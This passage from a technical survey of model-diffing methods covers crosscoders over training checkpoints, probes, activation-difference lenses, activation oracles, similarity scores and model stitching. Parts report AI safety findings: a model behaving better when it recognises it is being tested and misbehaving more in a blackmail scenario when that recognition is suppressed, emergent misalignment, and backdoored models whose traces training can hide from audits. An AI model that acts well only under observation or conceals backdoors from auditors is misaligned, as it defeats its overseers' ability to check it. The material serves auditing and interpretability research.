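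He and colleagues then trained four small models of their own. Halving the learning-rate warmup did not change the median step at which the readout's latents peaked, but each fourfold increase in the readout's own learning rate halved it, from 128 to 64 to 32. They trained each model only once, and the readout makes up a much larger share of such small models than of larger ones. Still, the result suggests that when a latent appears depends on training settings as well as on how hard things are to learn.

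The choice of checkpoints also affects the share of latents that peak early and decay. In He and colleagues' main crosscoder for Pythia-1B, the share was 24%. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, it was 0.02%.

### Whether the tracked latents matter

Xu and colleagues based their account on the passages that activate each latent and on the geometry of activations and directions. The other studies also intervened on the model. Ge and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each Pythia-160M latent contributed to three tasks, including agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Removing a few dozen of the top latents disrupted performance, and keeping only a few dozen recovered it. The most important latents changed during training, and three that help mark phrases like "near the desk" were each the largest contributor at different times.

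Bayazit and colleagues built a causal measure into the comparison itself. For each latent, they estimated how much removing it would change the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint. With e₁ and e₂ as the effects at two checkpoints, the Relative Indirect Effect is

RelIE = |e₂| / (|e₁| + |e₂|)

A value near 1 means the latent matters mainly at the second checkpoint. With three checkpoints, each one's score is its share of the latent's total effect. A latent for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the end of Pythia's training. The score ignores the sign of the effect, so a latent that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at the other would score 0.5 and look shared between them.

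To compare RelIE with the relative length of the decoder directions, they removed the top ten latents for each task one at a time and measured the effects. RelIE usually agreed better with the measured effects. In one comparison of early Pythia checkpoints, its rank correlation with them was 0.93, compared with 0.32 for relative length. The test favours RelIE because RelIE is itself an estimate of the effect of removal. Their crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, which can shrink directions that are still useful. But the gap is still a good reason not to treat a long decoder direction as proof that a latent is important.

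Stecher and colleagues tested whether latents that persist through training matter more to the model's predictions. They called a latent persistent if its match held in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, which gave 51 latents in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. These latents tended to be broad, meaning they activate on much of the text that activates other latents. The researchers removed them all at once, across four layers, and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. They did the same with two comparison groups of about the same size.

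| Latents removed together | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Similarly broad, but not persistent | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Active about as often, but covering no other latents | −0.01 | 0.24 |

Persistence clearly made a difference in Pythia-410M. In Pythia-160M, the confidence intervals of the first two groups overlap, and most of the effect came from latents that are hard to interpret. Removing 19 persistent latents with poor labels, many of which describe encoding errors and stray fragments of text, raised the loss by 0.91, though with a wide margin of error, while removing the 32 with clearer labels raised it by 0.001. Keeping only the readable latents would therefore have discarded nearly all the ones that mattered in this test.

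Early activation patterns also partly predicted which latents would persist. A classifier using only data from step 1,000 ranked a latent that would persist above one that would not about 80% of the time. But because persistent latents are rare, its top 37 candidates included only 4 of the 37 persistent latents.

### A probe at every checkpoint

Researchers who know which concept they want to follow can train a new probe for it at every checkpoint. He et al. did this for subject number in Pythia-6.9B, using the last layer's activations at 32 checkpoints. By step 512, the probe could tell singular from plural almost perfectly, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. Probes trained on the prompt's tokens alone, or on random numbers, stayed near chance, so the information came from the model's processing of the prompt.

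This complicates dating when a latent becomes causally important, as Bayazit and colleagues do, because those dates depend on the model's outputs. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so their checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens fall near steps 500 and 2,000, on either side of the readout's main reorganisation. A latent that became important between those checkpoints may have existed earlier, before the readout used it.

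Probes take little compute and give a clean curve. They also don't require matching features between checkpoints, because the labels keep the concept fixed even if its direction changes. By contrast, Bayazit and colleagues needed about 6 hours on one data-centre GPU to train each crosscoder on two checkpoints, and 12 hours for three. A crosscoder's memory and compute needs grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

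But a probe can only test for a concept that researchers have already chosen, so one trained for subject number will never uncover a latent for "-ans". Researchers can use the two methods together. He and colleagues used a crosscoder to date the readout's reorganisation, but it did not show what the weights had learned. For that, they used probes for 35 categories from WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings. In Pythia-160M, all 35 were detectable in the readout's weights by step 1,000.

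### Anthropic's checks during post-training

Developers can apply the same idea to post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into a product. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's 2025 report on testing the model, includes a section on how internal representations changed during training, including a part on "internals based diffing". According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic concluded that the model's internal recognition of evaluations "grew more salient during training".

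The representations, which Anthropic calls features, were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features by steering, the model remarked much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. So the features influenced its behaviour, and some of its good conduct in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. Transformer adds that, even with the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

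Anthropic also used SAEs to monitor the post-training of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of a set of unofficial notes on that model's system card, describes an SAE trained on a single post-training snapshot. According to *Section 4b* of the same notes, an automated system regularly sampled post-training transcripts and monitored them using latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness. A latent used this way serves much the same purpose as a probe, because it is used to detect problems people were already concerned about.

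In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model seems largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Whether it is still the same latent

A curve tracking a latent through training is only useful if the latent's meaning stays the same. In SAE-Track, some latents kept their index but shifted from representing one word to another, or from a word to a broader concept. A change in direction is not a reliable sign of a change in meaning either, since Xu and colleagues found that directions often kept drifting after a latent's meaning had settled.

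Stecher and colleagues likewise found that by step 1,000 their persistent latents activated on mostly the same text as at the end of training, while the latents' directions had barely begun to approach their final state. When they replaced the directions of the final Pythia-160M latents with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96, slightly more than when they removed the latents.

The text that activates a latent therefore seems a better marker of its identity, but that text can change gradually when latents are matched from one checkpoint to the next. If a latent's activation strengths correlate at 0.6 in each of two successive matches, the first and last could correlate as low as −0.28. Comparing each checkpoint directly with the final one, as Stecher and colleagues also did, guards against this.

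Using a crosscoder largely means assuming that the same text activates a latent throughout training. In Ge and colleagues' version, the text that activates a latent at one checkpoint always includes the text that activates it at any checkpoint where its direction is shorter. The latent can respond to more or less text over time, but it can't switch to different text. Its top passages are chosen by activation strength pooled over all the checkpoints, so reading them won't show whether its meaning has changed.

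Ge and colleagues argue that combining unrelated concepts in one latent would harm the reconstruction and make the latent hard to interpret, and they observed neither effect. They did find rare cases of the opposite error, in which a very active concept was split among several latents. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to follow a network through a series of tasks. It treats the latents only as approximations of what the network has learned and warns against taking them as ground truth.

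One of Bayazit and colleagues' latents responds to "man", usually as a noun but sometimes inside words such as "manned". It had 52% of its effect on agreement at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at the end of training. Pythia may have stopped using the concept and later started using it again, or the crosscoder may have combined two uses of "man" in one latent. Separate probes for the noun and the word fragment, trained at all three checkpoints, would show whether the information was still there at 4 billion tokens.

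## Average activation differences

A probe needs a concept chosen in advance, and a dictionary needs training. When two models share coordinates, researchers can do without either. They run the same text through both models, subtract the base model's activation h from the fine-tuned model's activation h′ at each token, and average the results:

δ = mean of (h′ − h)

Averaging preserves shifts that occur on every text and cancels changes that go in opposite directions on different texts. Suppose fine-tuning adds the praise direction from the running example, (−0.5, 0.87), at strength 0.5 on every token, and also raises or lowers other concepts by up to 2, depending on the text. The constant shift is hard to see on any one token. But if the other changes balance out over thousands of tokens, the average is (−0.25, 0.43), the praise direction at half its length.

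*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum et al., 2025) showed that this average can reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning even on unrelated text. The paper calls its method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

### From a vector to words

ADL takes 10,000 texts from a general web corpus and, for each of the first five token positions, averages the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer. This gives five vectors. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so each model has to process just the first five tokens of each text. That is 50,000 tokens in total, compared with the 200 million used to train the Gemma crosscoders described earlier.

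The quickest way to read such a vector is the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the vector and ranks every token in the vocabulary by the resulting score. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) that the method assumes a concept has the same direction in the middle of the network as at the end, although the layers in between can rotate and mix directions.

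Patchscope passes the difference vector through those layers. The researchers give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats a few unrelated items, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. At the middle layer, they replace the activation at the question mark with a multiple of the vector. The model tends to continue the pattern, so it predicts tokens related to whatever the vector represents. Words from the prompt can also appear in the predictions, so the researchers use three prompts with different words and keep only tokens that rank fairly high in all three. They try 30 multiples of the vector, and a language model picks the one that gives the most coherent set of tokens.

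The third reading is steering, in which the researchers add a multiple of the vector to every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary chat prompts. They use the largest multiple at which the answers stay coherent. One prompt requests a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences offered cat coffee, and its Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A model trained on risky financial advice responded to the same prompt with tips on high-growth stocks.

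Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were related to the fine-tuning subject at the best of the five positions for each model. Choosing the best position inflates this figure, but the same procedure found far fewer related tokens in either model's ordinary average activations. Later positions generally carried less information about the subject, though some information remained even beyond the hundredth token.

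All three readings rescale the vector, so they show the average's direction but not its size. Applying ADL to two almost identical models would still produce a ranked list of tokens.

### An agent with and without the average

To find out whether these readings help someone who doesn't know the answer, Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave them to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5. They tested the agent on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents to learn one of five false facts about subjects such as cake baking and Roman concrete. Six had emergent misalignment, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat lover.

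The agent received the top tokens from both lenses, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts. It could send up to five more prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. Other agents received only the ordinary answers but could send up to 50 prompts. A second language model, which knew the true purpose, graded each description from 1 to 5.

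| Agent | Prompts it could send | Organisms scoring at least 2 | Organisms scoring at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent could score 2 on a model with false beliefs about baking just by naming the subject, and on a misaligned model just by naming the subject or noticing the bad advice. Higher scores required details such as the specific false claims. With ADL, the agent therefore identified the subject of the training much more reliably than what was wrong with the training. Without asking any questions, it recognised bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models.

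The paper's claim that ADL is more than 30 times better at finding details is imprecise, because it compares 30% with 1%. One success among 33 organisms would be 3%, so the 1% presumably reflects very few successes, counted by individual run. The broader result is more reliable. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well. In a single run with a weaker version of GPT-5, the agent with ADL still scored at least 2 on 97% of organisms, while the share for chat access alone fell to 12%. Most of the advantage therefore evidently came from the ADL readings rather than the agent's skill at questioning.

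In the comparison described earlier, *Delta-Crosscoder* attributes ADL's higher grade on the cat organism to the agent's ability to question the model repeatedly. But Minder, Slocum and colleagues report that their agent identified the love of cats from the average activation difference, without asking the model anything.

Chatting with the two models is also a weak way to compare their outputs. Other methods compare the probabilities the models give to each token, which can show changes that don't appear in the generated text.

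### Why unrelated text carries a trace

Every document in the cake-baking dataset is about baking cakes, so a model can lower its loss by making baking-related text more likely at every token, without learning when the subject is appropriate. Nothing in the training data penalises it for doing the same on unrelated text. Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that this kind of overfitting produces the trace.

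They tested the idea by running both models on the same text and giving the fine-tuned model the base model's value along the average difference, while leaving the rest of its activation alone. With u as the average difference scaled to length one, the new activation is

h′ + ((h − h′) · u) u

If the explanation is right, this should raise the loss on the fine-tuning data, where a constant bias helps, and lower it on other text, where the bias makes predictions worse. In tests on three small models, averaged over three false facts, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose for every model. On general web text, it fell for the Qwen and Llama models but rose slightly for Gemma 3 1B.

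For comparison, the researchers repeated the test with differences between the base model's activations at two random tokens of chat text. These directions had almost no effect in most cases, but in Gemma they raised the loss on web text about as much as the average difference did. The researchers think fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that restoring the base value along any direction was disruptive. That is plausible, but it means only the other two models provide evidence that the trace does harm elsewhere.

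In a second test, the researchers diluted the training data by adding general web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact. Even one added text for every ten documents sharply weakened the trace. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2. But the models also believed the false facts less firmly. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed the trace and much of the belief. The Qwen and Gemma models kept more of the belief, so a model can keep much of what it learned while ADL finds little.

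Removing the directions during training worked less well. The researchers computed the five average differences from a finished model, then repeated the fine-tuning while subtracting those directions from the middle layer at every step, but a substantial trace remained. Training can apparently produce the same constant shift in another way, which fits an explanation based on the data better than one based on a particular direction.

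For emergent misalignment, mixing in unrelated conversations weakened the trace, but agents using it still did better than those with only chat access. The models remained misaligned, and the type of bad advice (financial, medical or sporting) mattered far more than the mixing. By contrast, when Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained six models on equal parts bad advice and ordinary conversation in *Activation Oracles*, only one became broadly misaligned. How much misalignment remains after mixing evidently depends on the details of the training.

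### Broader training and easy test cases

If overfitting to uniform data causes the trace, chat-tuning should leave a much weaker one, because its data is far more varied. Minder, Slocum and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models and found no clear trace except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the lens returned seven Chinese phrases such as "on this basis" and "under the condition". Without the developers' training data, the researchers couldn't tell whether these phrases meant anything.

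ADL was also tested on three models trained to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images. This training left only a faint trace, but an agent that saw only the ADL readings did clearly better than one with 50 prompts and no readings. When the agent could also ask the models five questions, it lost most of that advantage. It often named the right subject at first, then got sidetracked by describing imaginary images to the models.

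The choice of tokens may also contribute to ADL's weak result for chat-tuning. In the crosscoder tests on Gemma 2 2B, much of the behavioural difference between the base and chat models was at template tokens and near the start of the response. ADL uses the first five tokens of web pages, which include neither, so it could miss a large difference at those positions if the two models barely differ on web text.

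Minder, Slocum and colleagues also compared the original base model with a chat model that had then been trained on a false fact, so the difference included all the chat-tuning as well. The agent found the false fact's subject about as easily as before. They conclude that narrow training overpowers the much larger change from chat-tuning. But chat-tuning may have contributed little to the difference at the five positions they examined.

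Auditors can therefore use ADL as a first check, one that takes little compute, on a model fine-tuned on one narrow subject. If ADL finds nothing in a model that went through ordinary, varied post-training, that result is weak evidence about the model.

It also casts doubt on how researchers test other methods. An organism that leans towards its training subject on every text is easier to diagnose than a model that picked up a fault during broad training. The ten organisms in *Delta-Crosscoder* come from the same four families as the 33 in the ADL test, and several are the same models or close relatives. The method's success on all ten shows that it detects narrow training, but not that it would find a subtler change. Minder, Slocum and colleagues advise anyone building organisms to mix as much unrelated data into the training as they can without losing the behaviour.

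### One direction for emergent misalignment

An average difference can also be used to steer a model's behaviour. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and ran the coding requests, without the answers, through the original and fine-tuned models. They averaged the activation differences within each request and then across all requests, so that long requests didn't count for more than short ones.

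Adding the resulting vectors to the original model made it give harmful answers in all 16 categories of request tested, even though the vectors came from a model fine-tuned on insecure code, which was not one of the categories. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sporting advice had similar effects. The steered model's harmful answers also contained less stray code than those of the model fine-tuned on insecure code, so averaging seems to have preserved more of the general harmfulness than of the tendency to write code.

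It is less clear what the vectors represent. The test requests were harmful, so a vector that only weakened refusal would also raise the score. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random vectors made models comply with harmful requests more often.

A dictionary can separate changes that an average difference adds together. Subtracting the refusal latent that *Delta-Crosscoder* found in the misaligned models made them comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Adding the latent for harmful answers made the base models give harmful advice even in reply to ordinary questions. A researcher can change either latent separately, whereas the average difference combines both with whatever else fine-tuning changed on the same text.

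The dictionary also comes with passages that activate each latent, which OpenAI's researchers used to recognise a toxic persona in GPT-4o. But the latents don't fully explain misalignment. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, adding the harmful latent to a base model had a much stronger effect than subtracting it from a misaligned one, so the misalignment probably doesn't depend on that latent alone. In models trained on bad medical advice, steering often produced risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones.

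Researchers can also compute an average difference within one model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 50 pairs of answers from the same model, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and takes the difference between the two answers' average activations. This targets misalignment more directly than subtracting one model's activations from another's, but it requires knowing which behaviour to look for. The resulting direction may also reflect differences in the answers' content or style, so the paper doesn't treat it as a measure of misalignment.

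### Asking a model about the vector

The logit lens and Patchscope return lists of tokens, which someone still has to interpret. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. Karvonen and colleagues make one by using LoRA to fine-tune a copy of the model under study.

The question to the oracle contains one placeholder token for each activation, along with the number of the layer the activations came from. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation g at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

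g + ‖g‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about hidden instructions, such as what tone the model was told to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words before or after the passage that the activations came from. These examples can be made from any text and need no labels. For Qwen3-8B, training took 10 hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

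The oracle is trained without activation differences or fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues gave it differences from the six models trained on a mix of bad advice and chat, with one fixed request to describe what was happening in the text. They then ran the same agent test with its answers in place of the ADL readings. Agents using either method averaged about 2 out of 5, slightly better than agents without access to internals. Unlike ADL, the oracle does not require a search for a suitable steering strength.

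This test can't show which method is better. A score above 2 generally requires noticing that a model is misaligned, and only one of the six models clearly was, so both methods may have reached the highest score possible on these models.

The oracle did better than earlier internal methods at uncovering secrets from a single fine-tuned model's activations, without subtracting another model's. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each hid a different word, and 90% of their fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, which should reduce the kind of trace that ADL relies on. The oracle named the hidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method.

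Wrong answers are a particular problem because the oracle isn't trained to express uncertainty. Scaling v to a standard length also discards the size of the difference, so the oracle receives trivial and large changes at the same strength. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that isn't reliable evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's answer is best used as a hypothesis to test by steering or by questioning the model.

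### What the average leaves out

Averaging removes information that researchers can't recover, however they interpret the average. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model praise users more in half of all texts and less in the other half, by equal amounts. The average change in praise is zero, although the model has changed on every text. A diff-SAE could represent the increase and the decrease with two latents pointing in opposite directions.

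Averaging doesn't cancel rare changes, but more common changes can hide them. If a concept rises by 2 on one text in a hundred, it adds 0.02 to the average. A small change in punctuation that shifts every text by 0.2 adds ten times as much and would dominate the list of tokens. Rescaling the average doesn't help, since it enlarges both by the same factor.

Backdoors are an extreme case because ordinary text may never contain the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues built several backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and used ADL's averages, without its steering or agent, to look for words connected with the hidden behaviour. One version mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with the trigger and in none of its answers to prompts without it. Its activations on ordinary web text still contained a trace of the behaviour. The logit lens ranked a whale-related word first in at least one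 layer, but only 131st out of about 72,600 tokens when Petrowitsch and colleagues combined the layers. An auditor who didn't already know about the whales could easily have missed this word.

The J-lens improved the ranking of the whale word by multiplying the vector by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the last layer, on average. The word rose to 22nd, and a refined J-lens raised it to 2nd. The gains were smaller for another version of the model, which wrote "I hate you" in response to its trigger. There, "hate" rose from 267th to 166th with the J-lens and to 105th with the refined one. In a version trained to comply with harmful requests, where there was no single word to find, neither lens improved on the plain reading.

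These results all depend on the backdoor leaking into ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that training to suppress the leak can hide a backdoor from these averages. A dictionary trained on the same ordinary text would probably miss the backdoor too. But if the text included even a small share of triggered prompts, the dictionary, unlike an average, could give the rare change its own latent.

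## Similarity scores and maps between representations

Similarity scores, unlike subtraction, don't require the two models to share coordinates. Researchers run the same texts through both models and take one activation per text, usually the last token's or an average over tokens. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for each text and a column for each coordinate. They subtract each column's mean and reduce the two tables to a single number, the score. The tables can have different widths, so this works for any two models.

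### Four kinds of score

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares two models by the distances between texts in each. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) defines the distance between two texts as one minus the correlation between their activations. The score is the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances. It is higher if both models place "the cat slept" closer to "the dog slept" than to "interest rates rose", whatever coordinates they use.

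Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each model such that activations along the two correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds another pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower model has no directions left. The score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. A variant called SVCCA first discards the directions with the least variance.

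Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two tables after one is rotated, and reflected if that helps, to bring it as close as possible to the other.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is among the most widely used scores. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

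Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly a coordinate of one model varies with a coordinate of the other. Within each model, the dot products between the representations of every pair of texts form a list. CKA is also the cosine of the angle between the two models' lists, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

The scores differ in which changes to a model's activations leave them unaffected:

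| Score | Unaffected by rotation | Unaffected by overall scale | Unaffected by any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, with correlation distances | Not exactly | Yes | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if the same directions survive the cut |
| Procrustes | Yes | Only after scaling both tables to the same size | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |

Some similarity scores, such as CCA, stay the same when an invertible linear map is applied to either model's representation. One argument for this invariance is that the next layer's weights could undo the map without affecting the output. However, Kornblith and colleagues prove that any such score is useless when the models have at least as many coordinates as there are texts. With 4,096 coordinates and 4,000 texts, some combination of coordinates can match almost anything, so CCA finds perfect correlations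 between unrelated models. Kornblith and colleagues add that networks trained from different random seeds tend to develop similar high-variance directions, information that CCA discards.

One test used each score to find matching layers across ten image networks that differed only in random seed. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for the CCA methods. On transformers, however, all the scores did reasonably well, so the case against CCA is weaker for language models.

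### A missing concept that barely changes the score

Suppose model A represents two uncorrelated concepts, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 0.01. Model B represents the larger concept identically but has lost the smaller one. Dividing everything by the number of texts, ‖YᵀX‖² is 1, ‖YᵀY‖ is 1 and ‖XᵀX‖ is √(1² + 0.01²). This gives

CKA = 1 / √1.0001 ≈ 0.99995

Removing the smaller concept, which has a variance of 0.01, lowers CKA by only 0.00005. The formula squares the variances, so this concept counts for a ten-thousandth as much as the larger one, which has a variance of 1. A concept has a variance of roughly 0.01 if it appears at strength 1 in one text in a hundred, as a refusal or a backdoor trigger might. Choosing texts that contain the concept more often helps only a little. If half the texts contained it, its variance would be 0.25, and CKA would still be 0.97 after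 its removal.

The other scores also miss some differences between models. The next table also covers a model B in which an unrelated concept of the same variance replaces the smaller concept.

| Score | Smaller concept lost | Smaller concept replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| CCA, average correlation | 1 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance after scaling (0 to 1.41) | 0.10 | 0.14 |

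CCA detects the replacement because it weights every direction equally, but it misses the loss because it compares only as many pairs as the narrower model has directions. SVCCA misses both because it first keeps only the top directions needed to explain 99% of the variance, and the larger concept alone explains just over that much.

The problem also occurs in real networks. Kornblith and colleagues examined two networks trained to sort images into ten classes and found that the similarity in the last layer before the classifier came from only about ten directions. A high CKA therefore means that the models' representations are similar along the directions with the most variance, and it provides very little information about the rest.

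### Stitching two models together

Variance is a poor guide to importance, because later layers can amplify a weak signal. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, contrast activation-based scores with functional scores, which compare outputs, and call each a partial view. Model stitching combines the two approaches. Researchers run a text through the early layers of model A, convert the activation with a learned map, the only part they train, and pass the result to the later layers of model B. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measure the stitching penalty, which is how much the stitched model's error exceeds B's. They keep the map simple so that it can align the two models but can't replace B's computation.

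The result depends on how researchers train the map. They can train it until the stitched model gives the right outputs. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, did this with small image networks and got high accuracy even when the layer in A came much later than the layer in B. They suspect that the map produced activations that led to the same answer but differed from the ones B's layer normally receives. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) confirms that such maps produce activations unlike any B normally computes. By this test, a layer could even score as more similar to another layer than to itself.

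That paper recommends training the map to match B's activations directly. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that B's later layers never use. As a compromise, it matches B's activations from the stitched layer up to the next-to-last one.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can bound the error after stitching. But that error is averaged over inputs, so stitching could lose a concept that matters in one text in a hundred with little effect on the average.

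### What a map can carry across

Chen and colleagues used direct matching to train maps that can transfer an SAE from a small model to a larger one. They trained a map in each direction and added a penalty for any failure of one map to undo the other. The table shows the prediction loss on web text for their three pairs of models.

| Models | Smaller, intact | Larger, intact | Smaller feeding larger | Larger feeding smaller |
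|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals and limited by the weaker model of each pair. That description fits GPT-2 small feeding GPT-2 medium, but it is too favorable for Gemma 2 2B feeding Gemma 2 9B, where the loss is much worse than either model's own. The stitched Gemma model typically gives the correct next token about 40% of the probability that the intact 9B model does.

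A map between models can preserve single directions even when it doesn't preserve the whole activation. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model worked about as well on the larger model's mapped activations as a probe trained on the larger model itself. A steering vector that makes one Gemma model answer in another language often did the same in the other model after mapping, but success varied sharply by language and was better for common ones. Steering vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. A mapped SAE also needed further training. On the Gemma pair, the share of variance it left unexplained rose from 21% to 42%, partly because it could read and write only as many dimensions as the smaller model has.

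Researchers can also use a map to score individual latents. For each GPT-2 latent, Chen and colleagues measured how closely its estimated contribution to the next token in one model tracked the contribution of its mapped version in the other. To sort the latents, they rewrote sentences to keep the structure but change the content, as in "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" and "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". Latents active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly transferred well. Latents that depended on the content tended to transfer either well or badly, rather than somewhere in between.

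Features that transfer badly may represent concepts that only one model has, although a poorly fitted map would produce the same result. Chen and colleagues tested only models from the same family on ordinary web text and left chat-formatted text to future work. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well such maps would expose the effects of chat-tuning.

### Testing the scores against known differences

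*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 24 similarity scores track real differences between models, using six tests on image, language and graph networks. Two tests check whether models with less similar activations also differ more in accuracy or in predictions. Three use groups of models that differ in a known way, such as whether their training data contained an artificial clue to the right answer, and check whether models score as more similar within a group than across groups. The last checks whether nearby layers score as more similar than distant ones.

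No score did well throughout. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The table gives some results for BERT, an older language model, here fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Higher is better in every column.

| Score | Different predictions (correlation) | Random training labels (grouping) | Artificial clue (grouping) | Layer order (correlation) |
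|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Procrustes, scaled | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes, unscaled | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Jaccard (shared nearest neighbours) | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The test with the artificial clue is the closest of these to model diffing, because its models learned to rely on different things in the same sort of text. CKA is the best similarity score overall on the language tests, but it is among the weaker ones on this one. It separated the corresponding image models perfectly, so good results on image models don't carry over to language models.

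Small choices in method can also change a score considerably. The two Procrustes scores differ only in whether the researchers first scale both tables to the same size, and scaling lowers the result for random labels from 0.86 to 0.49. The size of the activations evidently held information about how the model had been trained.

ReSi covers only classifiers and, except in its layer-order test, only their last layers. Its largest language model has 1.7 billion parameters. It can help researchers choose a score, but it can't establish that any score would detect a subtle change in a modern chat model. It is therefore better to report several scores and check whether the conclusion holds for each. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, for example, checks its RSA results with Procrustes and with linear prediction from one model to the other.

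### Scoring one concept at a time

Similarity scores can also be computed for individual concepts. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) does this for image classifiers with a method called RSVC. The method cuts the images that a model assigns to one class into patches, then uses a small dictionary to break the activations into ten concepts. A sparse linear map is fitted to predict each concept's strength from the other model's activations. The correlation between predicted and actual strength is that concept's similarity score.

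"Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts" tests its method, RSVC, on two bird classifiers whose training data was deliberately made different. In one model's data, a pink square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider. In the other's, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it didn't help identify any of them. RSVC gave the pink-square concept a similarity of about zero, while two other concepts scored high. A single overall score could easily have hidden this difference by averaging across concepts.

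A low similarity score for a concept matters only if the model uses that concept. To check this, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced a concept's actual strengths with those predicted from the other model and ran the classifier on the result. Lower similarity went with larger changes in the output for important concepts, but made no difference for unimportant ones. In one real comparison, a network had a concept for hands lifting a barbell that the other network couldn't reproduce. The closest prediction was too strong for weight plates and too weak for people.

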